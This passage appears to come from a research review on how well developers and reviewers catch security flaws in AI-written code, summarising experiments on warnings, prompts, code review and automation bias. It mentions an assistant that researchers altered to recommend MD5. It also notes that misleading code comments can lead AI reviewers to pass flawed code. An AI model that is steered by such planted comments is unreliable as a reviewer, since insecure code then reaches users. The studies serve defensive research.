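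All three answers depend on how common each failure is. The best argument that developers catch fewer flaws in AI code is that the code already fits and works, so they have little reason to look. If that is right, reminding them to check should recover much of the loss. But if most developers couldn't recognise the flaw even when they looked, whether it came from an AI or a forum would make little difference to how often they catch it, and the best hope is safer code from the start. Developers may also trust an assistant so much that they believe it over an explicit warning.

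| Why the flaw gets through | General reminder about security | Warning about this piece of code | Safer code supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer didn't look | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The developer wouldn't recognise it | Helps little | Helps if they can find a replacement | Helps |
| The developer trusts the AI too much | May help little | May fail | Helps |

Safer code helps whether developers fail to look for flaws or fail to recognise them, so an experiment that changes the supplied code reveals little about why they miss flaws. With an assistant, even a reminder about security can change the supplied code, because developers may ask for secure code instead of reading more carefully.

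### What a reminder can and can't do

Attention to security clearly matters. In Yardim and colleagues' password experiment, freelancers scored much higher when asked to store passwords securely. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, most of the security specialists already knew about the problems they missed.

But half of the freelancers who were asked only for secure storage fell short of the industry standard. Most people in Oh's survey also missed each flaw, even though they had been told the code was vulnerable. They did better than the professionals in Oh's experiment, who had no such hint, although the two groups saw different code. Looking for flaws seems to help a good deal, but it is often not enough.

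### An assistant that recommends MD5

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, tested what happens when developers get more help than a reminder. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, they gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task and divided them into four conditions. In three of these, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to suggest MD5.

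MD5 is so fast to compute that it does little to slow a thief who is guessing passwords, but its output looks suitably scrambled and the login page works. A developer who remembers only that passwords need hashing could check the code, see a hash, and be satisfied.

The researchers studied three kinds of help: prompts to think about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password-storage guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and NIST, the US standards agency. All three improved participants' awareness of security. But 32% of those warned that the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak implementation. They thought it was secure, and many were confident.

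These people were wrong about the code, and the warning didn't correct them. Since they had been warned, a lack of prompting alone can't explain their failure. They also don't seem to have knowingly used weak code to save time, as some of the forum users in Acar's experiment did.

It is harder to say whether the cause was too little knowledge or too much trust in the assistant. The two are connected, because only a developer who doesn't know why MD5 is unsuitable has to decide whether to believe the assistant or the warning. To isolate the effect of trust in AI, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the same MD5 code and warning in a forum answer.

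The 32% is also imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size and only one received the warning, 32% is six people out of 19, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 57%.

### Warnings beside forum code

An earlier experiment shows how forum users respond to warnings. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, built a modified version of the site. A neural network identified insecure encryption code, and the site then did several things:

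- It showed a warning with the insecure code, marked the faulty line and explained the problem.
- It listed posts with similar code in which the network had found no common encryption problems.
- It put good examples in a green box with a check mark.
- If someone copied insecure code anyway, it blurred the rest of the page and warned them again.

For 99% of the insecure pieces of code, the researchers found another on Stack Overflow that served the same purpose and that their system classed as secure. Developers weren't reliably finding these safer alternatives.

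In the experiment, 16 participants used the modified site and 11 used the ordinary one. Most were students. They had an hour for five Java tasks, could use no other website, and received no hint that the study was about security. These are the shares of submitted solutions that were secure:

| Task | Modified site | Ordinary site |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an encryption method | 87% | 82% |
| Create an encryption key | 85% | 40% |
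| Accept only one server's certificate | 77% | 33% |
| Create a random starting value for encryption | 46% | lower, not significantly |
| Choose a secure version of the connection protocol | 38% | lower, not significantly |

Across all five tasks, the odds of a secure solution were about 3.7 times as high with the modified site, after adjustment for the task and participants' background. However, the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 to 9 times. The evidence for individual tasks is also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports p-values below 0.001 for the key and certificate tasks, but its percentages appear to represent 11 of 13 people against 4 of 10 for the key task, and 10 of 13 against 3 of 9 for the certificate task. A standard chi-squared test on those counts gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04.

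The first warning didn't seem to stop people from copying insecure code, since both groups copied about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones. But people with the modified site tended to discard the insecure code after copying it, while the others pasted it into their programs. Fischer and colleagues think this was probably because of the second warning, which appeared when someone copied code. Participants clicked on links in the list of alternatives only 22 times, and only four pieces of code from those posts ended up in a program.

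This supports the attention explanation, since people could find safe code once the warning interrupted them. But the warning also pointed to the faulty line, giving them knowledge that a general reminder wouldn't. The system was also designed to rank posts with only secure code higher in the site's search results. If that feature was on during the experiment, it may explain part of the improvement.

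On the protocol task, eight of the 13 people with the modified site submitted insecure code, all of it copied from snippets clearly marked as insecure. Some developers were therefore ignoring explicit warnings on a forum years before ChatGPT. They may not ignore warnings as often with an assistant, because an outdated protocol version may seem less serious than badly stored passwords. Still, the 32% who accepted weak password code may have done so without any special faith in AI.

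On the starting-value task, seven of 13 solutions were insecure. Four participants had reused code that the system had wrongly recommended. The other three had combined secure code from two correctly recommended posts. They took the line that creates the starting value from one post and filled it with an empty list of bytes from the other, so the value was always the same. Neither snippet was insecure as posted, so no warning about either could have prevented this. Participants needed to understand that the value had to be random.

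Participants who said they knew about security did no better than the others across the five tasks. But with 27 participants, the study could have detected only a very large benefit.

Warnings can help outside the laboratory too. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* compares the alerts and other security features that GitHub has introduced since 2017. All of them significantly improved security, but the size of the effect varied greatly with their design.

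### Safer results at the top of the page

The modified Stack Overflow still required developers to read a warning, accept it and find an alternative. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) tried an approach that needed none of these steps. They moved pages with secure code up Google's results and pages with insecure code down, without telling anyone.

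Researchers first recorded the searches of 192 developers looking for help with encryption. There was a 23% chance that at least one of the top three results led to a Stack Overflow page whose top answer was insecure. The researchers' new ranking of search results cut this chance to almost zero.

The researchers then asked 218 developers to write three short encryption programs, with either the ordinary ranking or the new one. Insecure pages made up 69% of the classified results under the ordinary ranking and 17% under the new one, but they drew 84% and about 33% of the clicks. In both groups, their share of clicks was therefore higher than their share of results. Clicking on a page isn't the same as adopting its code, but there is no sign here that developers avoided insecure answers when choosing what to read.

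The new ranking had much less effect on the finished programs. People with ordinary Google wrote an average of about 1.6 secure programs out of three, however much they searched. With the new ranking, those who searched less than the median also averaged 1.6, while those who searched more averaged 1.9. The significant improvement reported in the paper is this rise in security with the number of searches. Having the new ranking did not make a significant difference by itself, and the odds of a secure program could have been anywhere from about 24% lower to 55% higher with it.

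Participants also chose how often to search, and those who searched a lot may have been more diligent. However, frequent searchers with ordinary Google did no better than infrequent ones, so diligence alone doesn't explain the pattern. More likely, safer results help only people who use them, and some participants probably wrote code from memory or copied it from elsewhere.

This experiment changed the code developers were offered and didn't try to improve how often they caught insecure code. Its benefit lasts only as long as developers keep using the safer source, whereas someone who has learned why it is dangerous to build queries by joining strings can use that knowledge anywhere.

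### One paragraph added to the prompt

A developer can change the code a coding agent produces by changing the request. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) measured the effect of doing so, using descriptions of 100 small and medium-sized web applications. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements, for a total of 400 applications.

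The paragraph was quite specific. It told the agent to use parameterised queries, hash passwords with bcrypt or Argon2, and let users act only on their own data, among other things. Scanners then checked the applications for possible security problems:

| | Description only | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
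| High-severity findings in outside packages | 198 | 344 |
| Outside packages chosen per application | about 3 | about 6 |

The paragraph reduced the number of findings by about a third with both agents. Most of the reduction was in problems with settings that a scanner can easily check, such as missing instructions to the browser about what a page may do. The reduction seemed smaller for more complex applications, although the evidence for that is weak. Nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the findings, but the scanners treated both versions the same way, so the comparison is still useful.

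As a side effect of following the security requirements, the agents installed about twice as many outside packages, some of which depended on components with known vulnerabilities. They even added login features to applications that had no users. The number of serious findings per package didn't rise, so the packages weren't more dangerous on average. Andročec points out that developers are less likely to read the code in these packages than any other part of an application.

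No one in this experiment tried to catch insecure code, so it doesn't directly measure vigilance. It also can't separate a developer's attention from their knowledge, because the paragraph contains both. Someone who only remembers that security matters might type "make it secure", but to write Andročec's paragraph they would also need to know about parameterised queries and password hashing. However, one specialist can write it once, and a whole team can paste it into every request without understanding it. The paragraph would probably have protected the shop's order search, regardless of who was building it.

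Requests like this seem to work best when an agent starts from nothing and chooses the basic settings itself. Andročec contrasts the result with SusVibes, a test in which agents added features to existing open-source projects and hints about possible vulnerabilities didn't solve the problem. Mousavi and colleagues also recommend clear security instructions in prompts, but say developers still need to check the code and have enough expertise to do so.

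### When developers need both

One of Yardim's students shows how attention and knowledge can work together. The task told the student to use an AI tool but didn't mention security, yet the student looked up hashing and salting and read an OWASP guide that recommended Argon2, a slow, memory-intensive password-hashing method. The guide had no code to copy, so after looking at a Stack Overflow thread, the student asked Microsoft Copilot for "java argon2id" and pasted in the result. The code scored 7 out of 7, the best in the group. Copilot wrote it only after the student had thought to protect the password and learned which method to ask for.

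Developers would also need both to look and to recognise the flaw to catch the extra packages in Andročec's experiment. Among the Node.js applications built with the security paragraph, 67 used at least one package for passwords, login sessions or data storage that brought in a long chain of other components. All 67 had serious findings, averaging about five each. Another 12 used only equivalent packages without such a chain, and they had none. The difference could be as small as using `bcryptjs` instead of `bcrypt`. To notice it, a developer would have to open the list of packages and know that these two bring in different components.

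## Whether code review catches what the author missed

If the developer building the shop's order search misses a SQL injection flaw in the query, a colleague reviewing the change might still catch it. The reviewer doesn't have to get the search working and is reading the code to find problems. How much that helps depends on the flaw and on whether anyone has asked the reviewer to think about security.

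### Adding more reviewers

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. The application had seven known flaws of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. No developer found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done well partly by reporting anything that looked suspicious.

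The obvious remedy is to use several reviewers. If each has a chance *p* of noticing a particular flaw and they work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of reviewers | Obscure flaw (each has a 5% chance) | Harder flaw (20%) | Well-known flaw (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 84% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 94% |
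| 5 | 23% | 67% | 99% |

Three reviewers nearly eliminate the risk from a flaw that most people recognise, but an obscure one will probably get past five.

Real teams are likely to do worse than the table suggests, because their members aren't independent. Colleagues often have the same gaps in their training, and each may assume that someone else is checking security.

Average catch rates can also make extra reviewers look more useful than they are. Suppose half of a project's flaws are well known and half are obscure, and one reviewer catches 32.5% of them on average. Putting that average into the formula gives a catch rate of 69% for three reviewers. They would actually catch about 54%, because they would keep finding the same well-known flaws.

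Evidence from real projects is mixed. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) examined whether the open-source saying "many eyes make all bugs shallow" holds for security flaws in Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. Their results contradicted some other studies, which found that software with more reviewers was more secure, according to *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021).

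### Two flaws in a holiday system

Braz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Eighty received a version that inserted an employee number directly into the text of an SQL query, as the shop's order search does. The other 66 received a version that let employees buy extra days off without checking that the number of days was positive, so an employee who entered minus five would be paid for five days.

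Participants didn't know that the study was about security. After the participants had reviewed the code, the researchers told them that it contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
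| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Sixty-five percent is a high catch rate for people who had no security instruction. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, nine out of ten professionals wrote a query with the same flaw, with or without the code-generation tool. Reviewers have an easier job because they only have to criticise a query that is already written. The sample may also have raised the rate, since only 146 of the 472 people who opened the study's web page completed it properly, and they may have been unusually keen on code review.

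Many of those who caught the SQL flaw said it was common and easy to notice. One called it "literally school example of SQL Injection". The flaw involving a negative number of days has the same cause, which is that the program doesn't check its input, but people have no famous attack to associate it with.

After the warning, 46% of those who had missed the SQL flaw found it. Their most common explanation was that they had needed a reminder to think about security. Only 13% of those who had missed the other flaw found it on the second attempt, and several people mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. The warning may account for only part of the improvement, because no group reviewed the code a second time without a warning.

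### What "eight times more likely" means

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested reminders more rigorously. They randomly divided 150 participants into four groups and gave everyone the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code hashed passwords with MD5, the weak method that Naiakshina and colleagues' altered assistant recommended. It also wrote the user's email address and password data to a log file if the database returned an error, so anyone with access to the logs could read them.

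One group simply reviewed the code. The others were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of those groups also received a checklist. The general checklist had 22 items, and the tailored one had only the seven relevant to this code.

| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the log problem | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
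| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

According to the paper's abstract, asking reviewers to focus on security "increases eight times the probability of vulnerability detection", but the eightfold increase is in the odds. The probability of detection is the number of catches divided by the number of chances, while the odds are catches divided by misses.

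Across both flaws, the group without instructions made 8 catches in 66 chances. That is a probability of 12% and odds of 8 to 58, or 0.14. The group with only the security instruction made 44 catches in 82 chances, which is a probability of 54% and odds of 44 to 38, or 1.16. The odds therefore rose about eightfold, but the probability rose only about four and a half times. If the probability had risen eightfold, reviewers would have caught 97% of the flaws. (The 2021 paper similarly describes SQL injection as "seven times more likely" to be found than the other flaw, when the probability was about three times as high.)

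The ratio for each flaw also depends on how many people found it without help. The probability of finding the log problem rose about fifteenfold, but only one person in the first group had noticed it, and that person worked at a bank that emailed staff about sensitive data in logs. If one more person in that group had found it, the ratio would have been half as large.

A fourfold rise is still a big improvement for one sentence of instruction, and it suggests that many reviewers can recognise these flaws but don't normally look for them. However, 39% of the people given only the instruction still missed MD5, and most of those who explained why said they lacked the knowledge or experience. People who missed the log problem more often said they had overlooked it.

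Neither checklist produced a significant further gain. Some participants ignored their checklist or read it only after finishing the review. A checklist can also direct someone to the hashing code without telling them that MD5 is weak. One participant who had a checklist said of MD5, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice". But the groups were small. By a standard calculation, the MD5 results are consistent with the tailored checklist having any effect between a 13-point loss and a 28-point gain, so it may have helped some people.

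Ordinary reviews probably resemble those of the group without security instructions. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focused on when reviewing code. Only nine mentioned security, but once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. One participant in the 2022 experiment, who had no security instruction, missed the MD5 problem and explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment".

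Without a reminder, reviewers in the two experiments caught four different flaws 3%, 21%, 21% and 65% of the time. The average is close to the 30% assumed in the earlier invented example, but a reviewer's chance of catching a particular flaw may be much higher or lower.

### Flaws that passed review in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines which flaws get past reviewers who know a project well and have a stake in it, something experiments can't show. The study covers Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change needs a review.

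Researchers searched the comments on 404,878 code reviews from one software project for words such as "overflow" and "exploit", then read the matches. They found 516 reviews in which someone had pointed out a real security flaw and the author had accepted the criticism or changed the code. They also traced 239 security flaws from the project's bug tracker to the changes that introduced them, and found 374 such changes that reviewers had approved.

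Reviewers caught 516 of the 890 flaws counted, but 58% isn't a reliable estimate of the share they catch, because the researchers collected the caught and missed flaws in different ways and neither group is complete. A keyword search misses some catches, and the bug tracker can't include flaws that nobody has found. The comparison can still show how the flaws that reviewers caught differ from those they missed.

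Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws they could understand from a few lines of code, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated buffer size. They were more likely to miss flaws that required running the code or understanding a larger part of the program, including problems with input validation and with how the program manages logins.

The shop's joined query should be one of the easier flaws to catch, because the problem is visible in one line. The flaw that one of Bappy's engineers noticed, which let anyone edit anyone else's profile, is harder to catch because a reviewer has to ask how the program knows who is making the request, and the answer may be in another file.

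Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers missed more flaws in changes that affected more directories. They caught more when the review took longer and when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's code. People who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw, but in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to catch one. Everyone in that experiment had the same task, whereas experienced Chromium OS reviewers may have received harder changes, or too many of them.

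### Reviewing AI code and human code

All of this evidence comes from human-written code. In *CodeWars*, a small classroom study by Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues, 32 students reviewed AI code and human code without being told which was which.

At the University of Waikato, 14 students received five programs and a list of three types of flaw that might be present. Two were buffer overflows and command injection. The third was a format string flaw, in which a program treats a user's text as instructions for formatting its output, potentially exposing data in memory. The researchers had asked Google's Gemini to write two of the programs with flaws in them, and people wrote the other three. These are the percentages of students who said each flaw was present:

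| Program | Command injection | Buffer overflow | Format string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI) | 38% | 61% | 85% |
| 2 (AI) | 70% | 53% (absent) | 53% |
| 3 (human) | 64% | 45% | 37% (absent) |
| 4 (human) | 35% (absent) | 50% | 35% |
| 5 (human) | 10% (absent) | 60% | 10% (absent) |

On average, students found about 61% of the flaw types in the AI programs and 52% of those in the human programs. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that students were more likely to spot vulnerabilities in AI code. But the programs had different combinations of flaws, and results varied more between programs than between sources. For example, 38% of students found the command injection flaw in one AI program and 70% found it in the other.

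Some correct answers may also have been guesses. In the second program, students were as likely to report a nonexistent buffer overflow as the real format string flaw. If students were more willing to report flaws in the AI programs, they would have got more correct answers without spotting problems any better. The table contains only one false-alarm figure for AI code, which isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

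At Cardiff University, 18 students reviewed three login systems without a list of possible flaws, rating each from 1 (no errors) to 5 (many errors). The average rating was 3.3 for a system written by a student, 2.4 for one written by the AI model DeepSeek, and 2.7 for one written by an expert as a secure example. The students thus rated the expert's code as having slightly more errors than DeepSeek's, which did not limit failed login attempts or set any rules for passwords.

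The students were also bad at guessing who had written the code. Twelve of the 18 thought a person had written the DeepSeek version, and ten thought an AI had written the expert's. They often associated neat code with AI and mistakes with people. Because they guessed wrong so often, the study provides little evidence about how knowing the source would affect a review.

Experiments that label code as AI-written are a better way to test whether reviewers become less careful when they know an AI wrote it. The experiment by Singh and colleagues, described earlier, found no clear effect of the label, though its errors weren't specifically security flaws. The label could still matter for security, but there is no good evidence so far that it makes reviewers less careful.

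### What developers believe about reviewing AI code

Many developers think AI code is harder to review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used AI to help analyse 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads, and turned the arguments in them into a testable theory. Because the theory is based on opinions, it doesn't establish that any of its claims are true. Its sources overrepresent vocal early adopters, and some come from companies with a product to sell.

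A common opinion is that polished code "can lower the reviewer's guard". A clumsy program written by a person may look like it needs checking, while AI code with an equally serious flaw can be tidy and use sensible names. Other developers say they distrust AI code and read every line, as they would for an overconfident beginner. Agarwal and colleagues include both reactions in their theory, but it is not known which is more common.

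Another complaint is that AI code comes without an author's intent. A reviewer can ask a colleague who wrote the order search why it works as it does, but if an agent wrote it, perhaps nobody made a conscious choice, and the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose from the code. Some developers say this makes review slower, less effective and more tiring.

Whether a reviewer can spot a security flaw from the code alone probably depends on the flaw. A reviewer can see that the code builds a query by joining strings, even without knowing why the author wrote it that way. But the code may not show whether the shop wants support staff to see every customer's orders.

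A developer who pasted in an answer from Stack Overflow might also have been unable to explain it to a reviewer, although the original discussion was often still online. Missing intent is therefore a stronger reason to expect AI code to be harder to review when the comparison is with handwritten code than when it is with forum code.

### AI comments as a starting point

Reviewers can now get help from AI too. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether that helps people find more problems. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and errors in logic. Then 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, completed 72 reviews of three kinds:

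- In the first, they worked without AI.
- In the second, they started from comments by GPT-4, which they could keep, change or delete.
- In the third, they started from comments that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written these themselves and had ChatGPT reword them, but told participants that an AI had produced them.

Reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether they worked without AI or started from GPT-4's comments. Those comments had already identified 42% of the problems on average, so reviewers who started from them added very few. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Across all the programs, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviewers without AI.

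GPT-4's comments led to longer reviews, which raised an average of 11.8 issues instead of 7.7. But the extra issues tended to be less serious. Two developers outside the study rated severity from 1 to 3, and their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted problems and 1.6 for the other issues GPT-4 raised. In one case, GPT-4 missed a serious bug where the code used base 8 to convert numbers to hexadecimal, which is base 16.

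Reviewers who started from a complete list of the planted problems usually reported all of them. They still took about as long as reviewers without AI, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. If AI reviewers become good enough, people may well accept their findings but won't necessarily save time.

This is good evidence that AI comments affect where reviewers look, but weaker evidence that they don't affect how many serious problems reviewers find. The study's statistical model is compatible with GPT-4's comments having halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem. Most of the planted problems concerned general code quality, so a tool that pointed to security flaws might have helped more. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has finished, so that reviewers first look for problems without being steered.

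### AI reviewers on their own

An AI reviewer could reduce the number of flaws that reach users without making developers any better at catching them. If it finds and fixes the SQL injection in the order search, the shop's customers are safer even if nobody on the team learns what was wrong.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's reviews of 240 pull requests with earlier reviews by people. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. Its other suggestions weren't necessarily wrong, because human reviewers can overlook real problems or raise trivial ones.

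Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, avoided this difficulty by using bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. They collected 1,000 changes to popular GitHub projects, each with one known bug. In half of them a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half someone found it later. AI reviewers could explore the project's code, but didn't know that the change contained a bug. An AI reviewer succeeded if it identified the bug in one of its top five comments:

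| AI reviewer | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs found only after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Across both groups, the best model's success rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. A review by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

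Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. But they chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, so the 50% isn't an estimate of how often people catch bugs in practice. It is more informative that the AI found 64.2% of the bugs in the sample that human reviewers had missed.

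Every model did worse on the bugs that people had missed. This suggests that human and AI reviewers tend to struggle with the same bugs, so combining them helps less than the formula for independent reviewers would predict. However, people were better at noticing hard-to-maintain code, while the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs.

These were bugs in general, so the overall results don't show how well the models catch security flaws. They also don't show how many of the models' other comments were correct. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and someone would have to check them all. Newer models did well in the test by Belozerov and colleagues, but the researchers had asked the models to look for security problems.

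AI reviewers also had trouble with context, as the human reviewers of Chromium OS did. They were less successful on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. On 800 changes from two private code collections at a large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the change, compared with 46% in the GitHub projects. Misleading descriptions or comments in the code also sometimes misled the AI reviewers, so a false comment that the program had already checked the customer's input might be enough to get the shop's joined query through review.

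## What acceptance rates and automation bias show about scrutiny

An AI reviewer that misses the shop's joined query can also make the human reviewer less likely to catch it. Someone who sees a comment about a variable name and none about SQL may assume the query is fine. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool in industry, feared that colleagues would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

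Researchers who study automation bias call this an error of omission, meaning that a person misses a problem because the automated system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's incorrect advice, for example by letting an assistant replace a prepared statement with a query built by joining strings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on both.

### Evidence from cockpits and clinics

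Most of this research isn't about programming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of older automated systems made both errors in settings such as aviation and task monitoring. For AI, it relies heavily on studies of medical diagnosis. Six of its 12 main references on automation bias come from medical or health-informatics publications. The rest cover subjects such as monitoring, national security and data labelling, and none has a title about programming.

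In one of these studies, by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The result about effort probably applies to code too, since a developer can accept a suggestion with one keystroke but may need several minutes to rewrite it.

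Other results may not apply to developers as readily. A doctor who gets an AI's opinion on a scan is already trying to answer the same question, whereas a developer who asks for code to search orders usually isn't thinking about security. The developer can also run the code, which gives quick evidence that it works but almost none that it is secure.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can make people rely on it too much, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A clear explanation of a query that joins tables may therefore help a developer check that it finds the right orders, but also make them more confident about a security property they can't check as easily.

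Direct evidence about developers is still scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on pull requests written with AI, lists automation bias among the subjects for future experiments and field studies.

### Repairs from a supposed security tool

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) describes an experiment close to a classic test of automation bias. Its 72 participants, all master's students, reviewed proposed patches for seven real vulnerabilities in Java projects. The patches came from automated repair tools, not chatbots, and all had passed the tests. For each vulnerability, the students rated several patches as correct, partially correct or wrong, and chose one to adopt.

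The researchers first presented all the tools as general-purpose. They then told the students that some patches came from a tool specialising in security and let them change their choices. The claim was true for one group and false for the other.

Both groups then adopted more patches from the supposed security tool. Many of the changes were no improvement. In the group given true information, students switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. The real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. Papotti and colleagues think the students were deferring to authority.

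The 17 switches away from correct patches are good evidence that people can abandon a sound decision because of a label. But the students could reasonably expect a specialist tool to do better, and they had no way of knowing its record. Most (58%) had no experience finding vulnerabilities. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its choices without new information, and some students may have switched because they thought the researchers expected them to.

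The number of wrong patches adopted also overstates the students' carelessness. Before the labels, 281 of their 511 choices (55%) were wrong, according to the paper's table. But for two of the vulnerabilities, every patch was wrong and the students still had to pick one. Without those two, the share of wrong choices falls to 37%.

All the patches came from automated tools, so the experiment tested the effect of claimed expertise, not of automation. In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, an AI label seems to have had the opposite effect, putting some participants off a repair regardless of its technical merit.

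In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code with random labels showing the author's job level, either the lowest or "Principal", and whether the author had used AI. The job level affected the ratings, but the AI label didn't. Reviewers in these experiments responded to signs of expertise, and they didn't treat "made by AI" as one. Stack Overflow also shows such signs, through reputation and votes, so its users could make the same kind of mistake.

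### What developers accept and keep

Developers reject most of what AI tools suggest, which seems to conflict with the idea that they follow the tools uncritically. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a similar figure from ZoomInfo, a business-data company.

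Two other sources cover different kinds of work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed developers who used Cursor, an AI code editor. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed logs from short laboratory tasks, in which participants accepted 589 of 5,204 suggestions.

| Setting | What the AI offered | Share accepted |
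|---|---|---|
| Earlier Copilot study | Suggestions while typing | about 30% |
| ZoomInfo | Copilot suggestions | about 33% |
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | Code from Cursor | under 44% |
| Laboratory tasks | Suggestions while typing | 11% |

These figures don't show a trend, because the tools and tasks differ. A completion tool may offer suggestions whenever someone pauses, and they're easy to ignore. Someone who asks Cursor for a particular change has more reason to want the result.

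Developers also change or delete much of what they accept. Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development*, observed ten developers, who kept only 52% of the original suggestions. In the laboratory logs, Davalos and Zhang found that 14% of the longer accepted suggestions were intact at the end of the task, while participants had discarded 62%. None of the code that participants copied from a chatbot survived unchanged.

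By contrast, people who wrote stories and essays with an AI kept 93% of its text. Davalos and Zhang suggest that programmers engage more with AI output because running code exposes its faults. But the people, tasks and measurements also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) similarly reports that developers often treated suggestions as drafts. They also wanted supporting evidence from other people, which an assistant alone didn't give them.

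So developers don't usually accept AI code passively, but this is little evidence of whether they catch security flaws. In the study by Sabouri and colleagues, developers most often judged a suggestion by how easy it was to understand and whether it seemed correct. The shop's joined query meets both criteria. A developer could delete half of an assistant's suggestions because they don't work, rename the variables in the rest, and still keep every insecure query.

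Acceptance also depends heavily on habits and circumstances. Jiang and colleagues used 66,329 records from a large technology company to predict, before a suggestion appeared on the screen, whether the developer would accept it. Their method was right 92% of the time when tested on equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The most important predictors were the version of the programming software and the share of suggestions the developer had previously accepted.

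The developers may still have been reading the code. Some may do work that suits the tool, so they get better suggestions and have good reason to accept more of them. The software version may also matter because different versions tended to use different AI models. But if most decisions are predictable this way, acceptance is unlikely to be a sensitive measure of how carefully people read each suggestion.

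A high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a developer is inexperienced. In Google's *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, developers accepted more suggestions when they knew the programming language well and fewer when the suggestions were long.

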